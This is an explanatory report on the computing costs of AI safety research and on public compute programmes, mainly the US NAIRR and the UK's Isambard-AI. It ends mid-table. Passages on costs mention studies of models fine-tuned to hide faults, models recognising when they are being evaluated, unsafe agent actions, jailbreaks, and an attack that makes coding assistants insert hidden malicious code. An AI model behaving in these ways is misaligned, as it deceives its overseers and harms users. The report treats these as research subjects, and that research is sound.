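# Public compute for AI safety research: national programmes, access conditions and scale

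## What safety research needs computing power for, and what it costs

Public compute is computing capacity that a government funds or organises and awards to users free or below market price. The United States, the United Kingdom, California and the European Union all run or plan such facilities for artificial intelligence (AI) research. Some of the capacity goes to AI safety research, which aims to find, measure or reduce harmful or unintended behaviour in AI systems. Evaluators test what a model does and what it can do, interpretability researchers study its internal computations, and others test ways to train models to behave as their developers intend. These activities need very different amounts of computing power. One experiment may use a single chip for half an hour, while another uses 256 chips for more than three days.

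### Units and allocations

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first made for drawing images but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Research facilities usually award time on them in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so four chips running for a day use 96. Newer chips do more work per hour. Nvidia's H100 has about three times the peak speed of its predecessor, the A100. The H200 and GH200, which appear in many recent papers, have the same generation of processor as the H100 and differ mainly in memory and packaging, so an hour on any of the three is roughly equivalent.

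A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run regardless of hardware, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. A teraFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. Speeds should be compared at the same numerical precision, because chips perform more operations per second when each number uses fewer bits. A machine that reaches one exaFLOP/s at 8 bits is much smaller than one that reaches it at 64 bits.

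Researchers get time on a public machine through an allocation, a fixed award that follows an application or a call for proposals. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) describes the tiers of ACCESS, a US National Science Foundation programme. Small requests get quick approval and suit a first project, while large ones go through competitive review. Applicants therefore have to estimate their GPU-hours before they start, and if the estimate is too low, the project can run out of machine time halfway through.

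### Research compute and the safety tax

The "compute cost of safety" can mean the processing that a research project uses, or it can mean the safety tax, also called the alignment tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of building a safe AI system rather than an otherwise equivalent unsafe one. A research group uses its compute once and publishes the result, whereas a developer incurs the tax on every product in which it adopts the safer method. Formal models of AI labs' incentives concern this tax, not the compute used in research.

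*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both research compute and the safety tax. It tested whether text about AI systems in the training data affects how the finished model behaves, using language models trained from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours of research compute, at an estimated $35,000. In one version, adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, amounting to about 1% of the training text, reduced the share of test questions on which the model picked the misaligned answer from 45% to 9%. The safety tax was an average loss of 2 to 4 percentage points across seven tests of general capability in models that received such documents. A developer that copied the method would need only about 1% more compute to process the extra text, but would have a slightly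 weaker model to sell.

Tice and colleagues call this tax minimal. They may be right, but the evidence is thin because they lacked the compute to repeat their runs with different random seeds, so nobody can tell how much of the 2 to 4 point loss is chance. The loss also varied between tests. On a test of physical common sense where guessing scores 50%, the model that had the added documents throughout its training scored 55%, against 66% for the baseline. On instruction-following, it did no worse than the baseline.

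A grant of GPU-hours pays for research. It lowers the tax only if the research turns up a safer method that costs less performance.

### Querying a model through an interface

Researchers can do much safety testing without their own GPUs, by sending questions to a model over the internet and paying the provider to run it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use, reports a cost of about $9,011 for its experiments at January 2026 list prices, or $4,505 at the half-price rate that providers offer for bulk requests. A replication that left out one preliminary sweep actually cost $2,627.

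Costs rise when a model acts as an agent, taking many steps with tools, because each step adds to the history it has to process. *Risky-Bench* (2026), which looks for unsafe actions by agents in everyday assistance tasks, also relied wholly on commercial interfaces. It ran seven agents through about 1,000 tasks each, averaging 20 turns per task. The paper estimates a total of $1,500, which looks too low, since its own prices and counts of tokens (words or pieces of words) give about $2,400. Harder tasks and repeated attempts cost far more. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same kind of set-up but is not a safety paper, reports about $24,000 for one experimental setting and nearly $30,000 for another, including $17,692 for software-engineering tasks.

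A public supercomputer is of little use for such work if the model is proprietary. The researcher needs money or credits to pay the provider, and model access, which is permission to query, inspect or modify a model. The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, so a researcher can run the same tests with an allocation of time on a public supercomputer.

### Interpretability on open-weight models

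Interpretability researchers have to record the numbers inside a model as it runs, which they can't do through an interface alone. Most of the work outside the large companies therefore uses open-weight models, often small ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) largely uses Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model with four billion parameters. A transcoder is a network that imitates one layer of a model using a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that a person can make sense of each. Training one on a single layer takes about three hours on one H200. The study needed many transcoders in different configurations, and its itemised compute adds up to between 900 and 1,000 H200-hours, about three quarters of it for training.

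Evaluation can also take more computing power than training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the tests that researchers use to grade sparse autoencoders, a related tool. Its main evaluations took 500 to 650 H100-hours, while training the autoencoders took fewer than 100. The whole project used an estimated two to three times the itemised total. All of it ran on one GPU at a time, so a group with a single high-end GPU could have done the same work in a few months.

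### Fine-tuning models to show a chosen fault

Testing whether an audit can find a hidden fault requires a model known to have one. Researchers make such models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They call the results model organisms, by analogy with laboratory mice. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five faulty models and five controls. The stated total for the ten is 33.4 GPU-hours on an H100, although ten runs at the stated 125 minutes come to only about 21. Either figure is a small share of the roughly 541 GPU-hours used in the whole study. Testing the auditing method on the models took another 993 runs and 290.8 GPU-hours.

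In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), training each misaligned model took 20 to 75 minutes on one GPU, depending on the model's size. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. One GPU is enough to start this kind of research, and the total computing time depends mainly on how many variations are trained.

### Pretraining small models on altered data

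To study what a model learns during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, researchers have to train models from scratch, because fine-tuning an existing model cannot settle the question. They need at least two models for comparison, one trained with the altered data and one without. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections, which another model had written to fit a list of values, into about a tenth of the documents in a pretraining corpus. Training a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens took about 790 GH200-hours, and training one of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens took about 6,300.

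The larger run changed the finding. Minder and colleagues compared models trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining with models trained on them only at the end, and scored both on moral dilemmas in which one choice was risky. Starting early raised scores by about 4 percentage points at the smaller scale and 19 at the larger. A group with only enough compute for the 790-hour version might reasonably have concluded that timing hardly matters.

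Image generators take less compute to pretrain. *No Safe Dose* (2026), which studies how unsafe training images affect a generator's output, reports 21 pretraining runs that used about 2,581 GPU-hours in total, or about 123 each, within an original budget of about 3,400. Eight of those runs repeated two conditions with new random seeds, a check that Tice and colleagues had to forgo.

Groups outside the large companies get the hardware for such work from several donors. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data, acknowledges GPUs that the cloud company CoreWeave gave to the non-profit EleutherAI, and time on Isambard, a British public cluster, for its tampering experiments. Tice and colleagues, who closely followed its training recipe, also thank Isambard's operators.

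### Safety training at frontier scale

We found no published figure for the compute used in safety training of the most capable commercial models, though one may exist. The gap is awkward because this work most directly affects the systems people use.

Small-scale figures give little idea of what safety research costs overall. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) itemises safety training on open-weight models through a commercial fine-tuning service. The priced items range from about $2 to about $50, and most cover one to three runs. Figures for a complete training pipeline give a slightly better idea of safety training's share of compute. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an open model well short of the frontier, reports that about 4,000 of some 250,000 GPU-hours (1.6%) went to post-training, the stage after pretraining that turns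 a text predictor into an assistant. That share covers all post-training, of which alignment is only one part.

That percentage is not a safe estimate for a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Tice and colleagues say they left out several post-training methods that frontier labs now commonly use, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These methods can require a lot of computing power, and when a lab trains for usefulness and safety at the same time, it is not obvious how much of that computing power to attribute to each.

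### From a training plan to a price

An applicant who knows the size of the model and the amount of text can work out the GPU-hours for a pretraining run with three lines of arithmetic. The first gives the work that one chip does in an hour. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training models with synthetic text, quotes the H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision as 989.4 teraFLOP/s. Real programs never reach the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, close to the 39 to 42% that Minder and colleagues report, an hour yields

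989.4 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

The training run itself takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For 7 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens that comes to

6 × 7 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^11 = 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

Division gives the award to ask for:

2.1 × 10^22 ÷ 1.4 × 10^18 ≈ 15,000 GPU-hours.

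The result depends on the assumed utilisation. *It's All Training* assumes 20%, which would double the hours. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) compared measured training times with estimates that assumed full utilisation. With the software's default settings, training took six times as long as estimated. Careful tuning then made it 4.3 times faster on average.

Real training runs provide a fair check on the formula. For the larger model of Minder and colleagues, it predicts about 6,300 GPU-hours, which matches their reported figure. For the models of Tice and colleagues, trained on 550 billion tokens at a measured 449 teraFLOP/s per chip, it predicts about 14,000 GPU-hours, but they report 20,000. Their count includes post-training, though that used comparatively little text. The rest of the gap presumably comes from things the formula leaves out, such as long documents,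 saving checkpoints and restarts.

Renting an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 by August, according to Silicon Data figures cited by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). At $3, the 15,000 hours cost about $45,000. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At the new rate, the same run costs about $67,500. *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a compilation by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, lists rates from $1.38 on small marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest clouds. Tice and colleagues assumed $1.75, and at the August rate each of their models would cost $60,000 rather than $35,000. Unlike a grant in dollars, an allocation in GPU-hours protects its holder from such changes.

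A project also needs more than one run. Four variants of the 7-billion-parameter model would take 60,000 GPU-hours even without mistakes, which are common. Developing the corpus in *It's All Training* took 16,044 GPU-hours, of which 6,145 went into the final version and the rest into exploratory work.

Some of this research can be done more cheaply by starting from a model that somebody else has pretrained. Tice and colleagues tried adding their documents only in a final stage of one billion tokens. By the same arithmetic, that stage takes about 30 GPU-hours, or less than $100 at the August price. This shortcut kept most of the benefit. After post-training, the models chose the misaligned answer 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout training and 34.9% without them. Minder and colleagues, however, found that material added only late in training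 had no effect in their tests on moral dilemmas, although it was enough to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. The two teams inserted different material and asked different questions, so both results may well hold. But nobody could have known when the shortcut works without also paying for the full runs.

### What academic researchers have

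Four H100s running continuously would need more than five months to deliver 15,000 GPU-hours. Most academics have less than that. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed them in April 2024 and received 50 replies from 35 institutions, mostly from doctoral students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and those with better access could keep four for weeks. Only 10% had access to H100s. Some 85% had no budget for cloud computing, partly because of its price. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. Some complained of waiting two or three days for a GPU, and 41% could not run a job across more than one machine, which rules out most large models regardless of running time.

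Most respondents used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run them and train small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. These are also the cheaper kinds of safety research. Only 17% pretrained models, all with fewer than one billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues calculate that a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take 170 days to pretrain on four A100s, even with a carefully tuned training setup.

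The sample is small and was recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But an earlier, larger survey of language-technology researchers had similar results. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of participants had access to fewer than eight GPUs, and 57.4% had been unable to run some experiments for lack of resources. Fifteen people, 6.6% of the sample, accounted for 85.6% of all the GPUs.

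The evidence is mixed on whether more chips would produce better research. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified 5,889 papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI products. They used a language model to extract the hardware details from each paper and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. The median paper used four GPUs. Citations correlated modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with total processing speed. At one conference, ICLR, rejected papers had used somewhat less compute on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions looked very similar. Pretraining was the only phase of research that used significantly more GPUs than the others.

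Hao and colleagues write that more GPUs do not inherently bring more impact, but also that compute makes publication in top venues more likely. The evidence for both claims is weak. Only about 16.5% of the papers stated how many GPUs they used, and where both a paper's figure and its author's own count were available, 46.4% of authors reported more GPUs than the paper did. Well-equipped institutions also differ from others in reputation and staff, and simple correlations do not account for this. The most serious problem for anyone deciding whether to fund public compute is that a sample of finished papers leaves out the experiments researchers never attempted because they lacked the hardware.

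Shared national machines are the usual remedy, but institutions that already have advantages use them most. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive class in the United States, made up about 71% of users and used roughly three quarters of the computing time.

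## The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the US government's main scheme for giving researchers outside the large companies computing power, data and models for AI research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it, with help from other federal agencies and private donors. Researchers apply through one website and receive either time on existing university and government machines or credits from companies, as NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own. By September 2026, NSF counted more than 800 supported research projects. Some of these concern AI safety, which had priority in the first call for proposals but is now a smaller part of the programme's stated aims.

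### From the task force to the operations centre

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered a task force to plan the resource. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for machines, data and software, in instalments of $750 million every two years. An organisation to run the system would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year. The task force wanted the system to have enough capacity for many users and to be able to train demanding models. It also proposed an ethics board to help write criteria for screening research for threats to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

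Congress has not passed a law to establish the full programme. The existing programme grew out of a pilot that the task force had suggested as a quick start. In October 2023, President Biden told NSF to launch the pilot within 90 days (Bates, *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*). NSF opened it on 24 January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and foundations (insideHPC, *NSF to Launch Advanced Computing National AI Research Resource Pilot*, 2024). President Trump later revoked Biden's order, but the pilot kept running, an NSF spokesman told FedScoop (*Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*). The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended an operations centre to make it permanent.

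NSF awarded the centre on 1 September 2026. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), and that the award is $35 million over five years. The two will build a single national portal, coordinate the organisations that provide machines, and train and support users. Under the terms of the competition, in NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the centre cannot spend the money on buying or running researchers' hardware, on its own research, or on competitions to select new machines. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

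The award comes to $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force expected to spend on coordination. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because separately funded teams still run parts of the pilot. The bigger difference is that the award includes no equivalent of the task force's $2.25 billion for hardware.

### How a project gets machine time

Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a training session for applicants, describe two main ways to request resources. One is a start-up request, which needs only an online form and an optional one-page document. Reviewers answer within two weeks, and an approved project gets up to three months on one machine. Researchers mainly use this time to measure how long their code takes to run, so that they can justify the amount of computing time they ask for in a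 larger request. Some start-up projects also produce finished research. A Cornell team used one to build KnotGym, a simulated environment that tests whether AI systems can untie and tie knots, and presented it at a leading AI conference.

A full request is a three-page document covering the scientific goal, the resources needed, the support needed and the team. At least two reviewers read each request, in a roughly monthly cycle. They consider whether the project fits the programme's focus areas, is ready to start, is feasible and needs what NAIRR offers. They also consider whether the team has relevant experience and has estimated its needs soundly. A committee with a member from every resource provider then matches successful projects to machines, and may offer less than the team requested or a different machine. Applicants receive a decision within three months, wait another one to three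 weeks for their accounts, and have 12 months to use the time.

All users, including the lead researcher, must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. Most machines are open to non-US citizens, and companies sometimes qualify. NAIRR publishes each project's title, abstract and leader's name, and requires progress reports and open results. The open-results rule suits most academic work but is awkward for safety research that finds methods an attacker could use.

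The arithmetic in many applications is weak. One of Michael and Middelkoop's examples requests 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four A100s per node, which is 72,000 GPU-hours. It cites earlier experiments that took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours, but doesn't explain how the total follows from them. An example they rate excellent lists 200 training runs across four tasks and cites the team's measurement of about 500 A100-hours per run. It splits the work between two machines, requesting 50,000 GPU-hours on one and 25,000 hours of Intel's AI chips on the other.

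An allocation can also take the form of credits. Another example rated excellent requests $16,000 for a year's use of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to answer questions from visitors to a scientific website. (Its sums are slightly off. The tokens it lists would cost $1,375 a month, not the stated $1,335.)

Awards of machine time vary widely. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on TACC's Lonestar system for work on proteins. A project on vision models received 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta, a machine at the University of Illinois, according to NYU Tandon, which ran the project. On Delta's A100s, that is equivalent to about 17,000 H100-hours, roughly enough to pretrain a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Most interpretability or fine-tuning studies would need far less.

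Researchers who do not get time through NAIRR can try ACCESS, an older NSF programme that allocates some of the same machines. That route is also uncertain because, as Allen and Taufer note, the NSF award that supports ACCESS is due to end in 2027.

### What companies give

NAIRR's partners include some of the companies whose models safety researchers study. The following table shows the partners' main pledges of compute and model access during the pilot, as listed by NSF.

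| Donor | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud | General |
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure cloud credits, with access to models including OpenAI's | General |
| Voltage Park | One million H100-hours | General |
| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 projects | General |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours | Training a foundation model for science |
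| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits | Safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Historically Black and minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers | Climate change |

Seven of the partners put a dollar value on their pledges, for a total of about $57 million, well above the operations centre's $35 million. But the donors set these values themselves, and a cloud company that gives away time on idle chips loses much less than the list price.

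OpenAI's $1 million in credits is the only pledge in the table earmarked for safety. *EvalDetectBench*, the study of whether models can recognise a test, cost about $9,000 at list prices, so the credits would pay for about 110 studies of that size, or only 33 to 41 of the more expensive agent experiments, at $24,000 to $30,000 each. IBM also offered useful datasets and benchmarks for evaluating safety and trust, but researchers would still need compute to use them.

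Donated computing is less dependable than a government's own machines. In September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop's slides listed donated clouds from Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "On Pause", with no reason for the pauses or date for a restart. The paused Nvidia service, DGX Cloud, had made up most of the company's pledge.

Donors also have some influence over who uses which resources, since their representatives sit on the matching committee. A company could therefore see a plan to look for faults in its own product before the work starts. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from private partners. This option protects a study of open-weight models, but it isn't available to researchers who need donated credits to test a proprietary model.

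### The pilot's total capacity

The figure cited for the pilot's capacity, 3.77 exaFLOPS or about 5,000 H100s, is unofficial. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University calculated it by adding up the peak speeds of six computing facilities at 16-bit precision as of April 2024. The number of chips depends on the version of the H100. At 989.4 teraFLOP/s each, the speed used earlier for pretraining estimates, 3.77 exaFLOPS is about 3,800 chips.

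It also overstated what researchers could use. About 87.5% of the capacity belonged to Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory due to shut down that October. NAIRR projects could use only part of Summit's time, and Summit accepted only projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine. The other five facilities together had about 0.47 exaFLOPS.

The machine list that Michael and Middelkoop presented in September 2025 allows a newer estimate. The federally supported systems on it had 872 A100s and 1,360 chips of the H100 generation, most of them on TACC's Vista (608) and on DeltaAI at the University of Illinois (456). Counting each A100 as a third of an H100 gives the equivalent of about 1,650 H100s, or 1.6 exaFLOPS at 16 bits. This leaves out older GPUs, specialised AI chips and all donated compute, but it also includes capacity that NAIRR users can't have, because they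 share many of these machines with other scientists. Excluding Summit, the total speed of the federal machines had more than tripled since CSET's count but was still less than half the headline figure.

Awards of machine time are a better measure of what the pilot gave researchers. CSET counted about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours allocated to AI projects by mid-2024. Excluding 750,000 hours with no named machine, it estimated the total at 3.2 × 10^24 operations at full speed, which would take one H100 about 900,000 hours. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park later pledged one million H100-hours, more compute than CSET's total. At the August 2026 price of nearly $3 an hour, renting that much time would cost about $3 million.

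NSF expected Horizon, at TACC, to start operating during 2026 with 100 times the AI capability of Frontera, its largest system until then. Horizon would provide about 17 exaFLOPS, based on CSET's estimate for Frontera and assuming the comparison is at the same precision. TACC's director says its new facility will supply computing that NAIRR users need, but not how much of Horizon's time they will get.

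### Safety in the calls for proposals

The NAIRR Pilot's first call gave preference to safety research. Its instructions to applicants emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and listed five kinds of project: testing and validating AI systems, making models more accurate while controlling bias, making them easier to interpret and better at preserving privacy, protecting them against adversarial attacks, and assuring that they follow societal values and safety guarantees. Fit with this theme was the first review criterion. Proposals on health, the environment, education or other subjects could still receive computing time, but with lower priority.

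That call produced 35 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). NSF-funded systems hosted 27 of them and the department's own hosted eight. Several concerned privacy or the safety and security of language models. Others mapped damage to permafrost, identified agricultural pests or built a model for aquatic science. The announcement does not break the projects down by subject, so the exact number of safety projects is unclear, but it was fewer than 35.

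A second, broader call opened on the day of that announcement, 6 May 2024. According to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, it invited projects "related to advancing AI research" and gave them 12 months instead of six. By October, NAIRR had made more than 150 awards, in fields from cybersecurity to wildfire detection. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes two awards to Stanford teams, one for training robots and one for monitoring intensive care patients. Both applications need reliable models, but neither is mainly a study of AI safety.

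The priority survived the change of administration in a weaker form. The task force's goal of advancing "trustworthy AI" became advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust". In the September 2025 list of focus areas, those three subjects share the first of six entries with AI methods for scientific discovery. The other five cover automation, sensitive data, simulation, open-source tools and training, and the word "safety" does not appear in the list. Researchers who study a model's internal computations or its resistance to attack still fit the list easily, but those who study whether models deceive their users would have to present their work as a question of trust. The operations centre is also part of a broader turn towards science. Its deputy director told Bruch that it aligns with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

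Research teams also need funding for staff, because a compute allocation does not pay salaries. A team that loses its grant may keep its machine time but have nobody left to use it. From April 2025, NSF terminated many research grants, including some on deepfake detection, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*.

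Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 review criteria include an equivalent of the ethics screening that the task force proposed. Reviewers check whether a project is feasible and relevant, but not whether it could do harm. The operations centre must set security requirements for users and partners, but the published criteria do not require users to follow particular safety practices when building a model.

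### Safety projects on NAIRR machines

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a 2026 review of the programme, features five projects, two of which bear directly on safety. In one, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette developed MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into adding hidden malicious code while its output still looked normal. The team concluded that attackers could target the AI system itself, as well as the software it produces. NSF does not report the attack's success rate or the GPU-hours used, so its summary does not show how easy the attack is or how much public compute it took to find.

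Doctoral students at the University of Utah used DeltaAI to test compressed language models. Compression makes a model smaller, for example by storing each parameter with fewer bits, so it can run on cheaper hardware. Developers usually check that a compressed model remains accurate. The Utah group also set out to measure its reliability, robustness and trustworthiness, any of which might decline even if accuracy does not. Bates describes the project as a first step and reports no findings or allocation size. The work suits a shared academic machine because it involves running many existing models and does not require training a large one.

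The other safety project in NSF's review is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service at Northeastern University for studying the internal computations of large language models. Most interpretability researchers don't have the hardware to run the largest open-weight models themselves. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and an H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten chips would barely hold the parameters, leaving little or no memory to run the model. The typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues had four GPUs. If a central facility runs the model and gives researchers access to its internals, they can share the cost of the chips.

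The Fabric runs on DeltaAI and uses NAIRR resources. Of the projects that NSF describes, it does the most to combine compute with model access, at least for open models. NSF still describes it in the future tense, saying it "will provide" insight into how models process information, and gives no budget, number of users or capacity. The Fabric shares DeltaAI's 456 H100-class chips with other projects, so it could keep only a limited number of very large models running at once.

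### Regional hubs

In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs. Under the terms in NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), each hub is a consortium of universities and colleges, preferably with companies, foundations and state or local governments as partners. NSF pays for coordination, for technical staff who run the systems and help researchers use them, and for training teachers and developing courses. The consortium must find all the money for chips, storage, software and cloud services from other sources.

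NSF expects to make about ten five-year awards of $4 million to $12 million, with no more than one per state or multi-state region. Applicants must already have the computing resources or be acquiring them, and must keep them available for the full five years. The first deadline is 4 November 2026.

How much new capacity this creates depends on the partners. A state that was already planning a cluster gets federal money to staff it, which could make the cluster considerably more useful because many researchers need help running large jobs. A region without a willing funder gets little beyond the chance to apply for a planning grant. The programme's three main goals are wider access to compute, faster scientific discovery and a trained workforce. Safety is not among them, though a consortium could choose to reserve compute time for it.

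### The CREATE AI Act

No statute establishes NAIRR, so it depends on NSF's priorities and the president's support. The CREATE AI Act would end that dependence by establishing NAIRR in law. Senators Martin Heinrich (D), Todd Young (R), Mike Rounds (R) and Cory Booker (D) reintroduced the Senate bill, S.4441, in spring 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Don Beyer (D) lead the House version, H.R.2385. As of 1 May 2026, Congress had not passed the Act, although an earlier version had cleared the Senate Commerce Committee.

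Under the bill, the resource would offer computing, curated datasets, training and what FedScoop calls structured access to AI models. It would also include testbeds, in a joint project with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Model access and testbeds would be particularly useful for evaluating AI systems. However, passing the bill would not by itself fund them, because Congress authorises programmes and appropriates money in separate decisions. The task force had asked Congress to do both.

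The bill's sponsors give different reasons for supporting it. Young speaks mainly of competition with China, though he also mentions safety. Heinrich says Congress must also safeguard against AI's potential harms. FedScoop's summary of the bill includes no safety or ethics terms that users would have to accept. The full text may contain some, since an earlier version cited the task force's report, which proposed ethics criteria for research on the system.

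## Isambard-AI and the UK AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the British government's equivalent of NAIRR. It gives researchers and companies free use of supercomputers at two universities. NSF mostly allocates time on existing machines, whereas the British government paid for new ones. The larger is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The other, at the University of Cambridge, was called Dawn and was renamed Zenith after an upgrade in 2026. AI safety is among the stated purposes of the grant for Isambard-AI, but the main calls for proposals since then have favoured other sciences and British start-ups.

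### The machine at Bristol

The government confirmed the funding in late 2023. A first phase of 168 chips was in use in 2024, and the full system opened to users in August 2025. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, such projects usually take three to five years from funding to deployment, and this one took less than two. It still opened later than planned. Under the grant's project description, in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, the whole machine was due by 30 September 2024 and research on it was due to start that December. The grant pays for five years of operation but ends in December 2029, so users lose about eight months unless the government uses its option to extend the grant by a year.

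Each GH200 chip joins an H100 GPU with 96 gigabytes of fast memory to an ordinary processor with 120 gigabytes. Four chips make a node, which has 864 gigabytes in all. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up about 800 gigabytes, so it would just fit in one node's combined memory. But only 384 gigabytes of that is the GPUs' fast memory, so running the model at full speed would take three of Isambard-AI's 1,362 nodes.

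The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) gives the machine's speed as over 21 exaFLOPS at 8-bit precision. That is about 4,000 teraFLOP/s per chip, a peak that Nvidia's chips reach only in a mode that skips half the arithmetic when enough of a model's parameters are zero. Ordinary training rarely uses this mode. Without it, the speed at 16-bit precision is about 5.4 exaFLOPS, more than three times the estimated total for all the federally supported machines on NAIRR's list in September 2025.

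Isambard-AI would deliver about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if every chip ran continuously. Maintenance and idle time reduce the actual total, but this figure is useful for judging the size of the awards described below.

### Dawn, Zenith and the twentyfold target

Dawn had 1,024 Intel GPUs. In January 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced £36 million to increase the AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold. By then Dawn had supported more than 350 projects, including work on personalised cancer vaccines, according to DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). The funding led to Zenith, which uses AMD's MI355X chips and is described as the upgraded version of Dawn in National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*. The government's *AI Research Resource* page (2025)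 still listed Dawn in July 2026 but now lists Zenith instead.

Zenith is one step towards a much larger AIRR. The government promised in January 2025 to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030 and has committed an extra £1 billion to do so, according to its guidance page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. If the starting point is Isambard-AI and Dawn together, the target is equivalent to about 130,000 of their chips. Even if a Dawn chip counts as equal to an Isambard-AI chip, a sixfold increase at Cambridge brings the total to about 1.8 times the starting point.

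Whether £1 billion can pay for the rest depends on how quickly chips get cheaper. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per chip, and at that price £1 billion would buy about 24,000 more, a fifth of what the target requires. The Cambridge upgrade appears to cost around £7,000 for each added equivalent of a Dawn chip, which would make £1 billion enough. But this comparison makes Cambridge look cheaper than it is, because Bristol's grant also covers the site, staff and electricity, while DSIT's announcement does not mention running costs or state the precision at which Zenith is six times as fast.

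### Who decides, and by what routes

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, manages eligibility and time on Isambard-AI and has discretion over priorities, according to a slide from STFC's *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024). It shares this work with DSIT and, more recently, with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which replaces DSIT in the latest documents. The table shows the routes for which they have published limits.

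| Route | Open to | GPU-hours per project |
|---|---|---|
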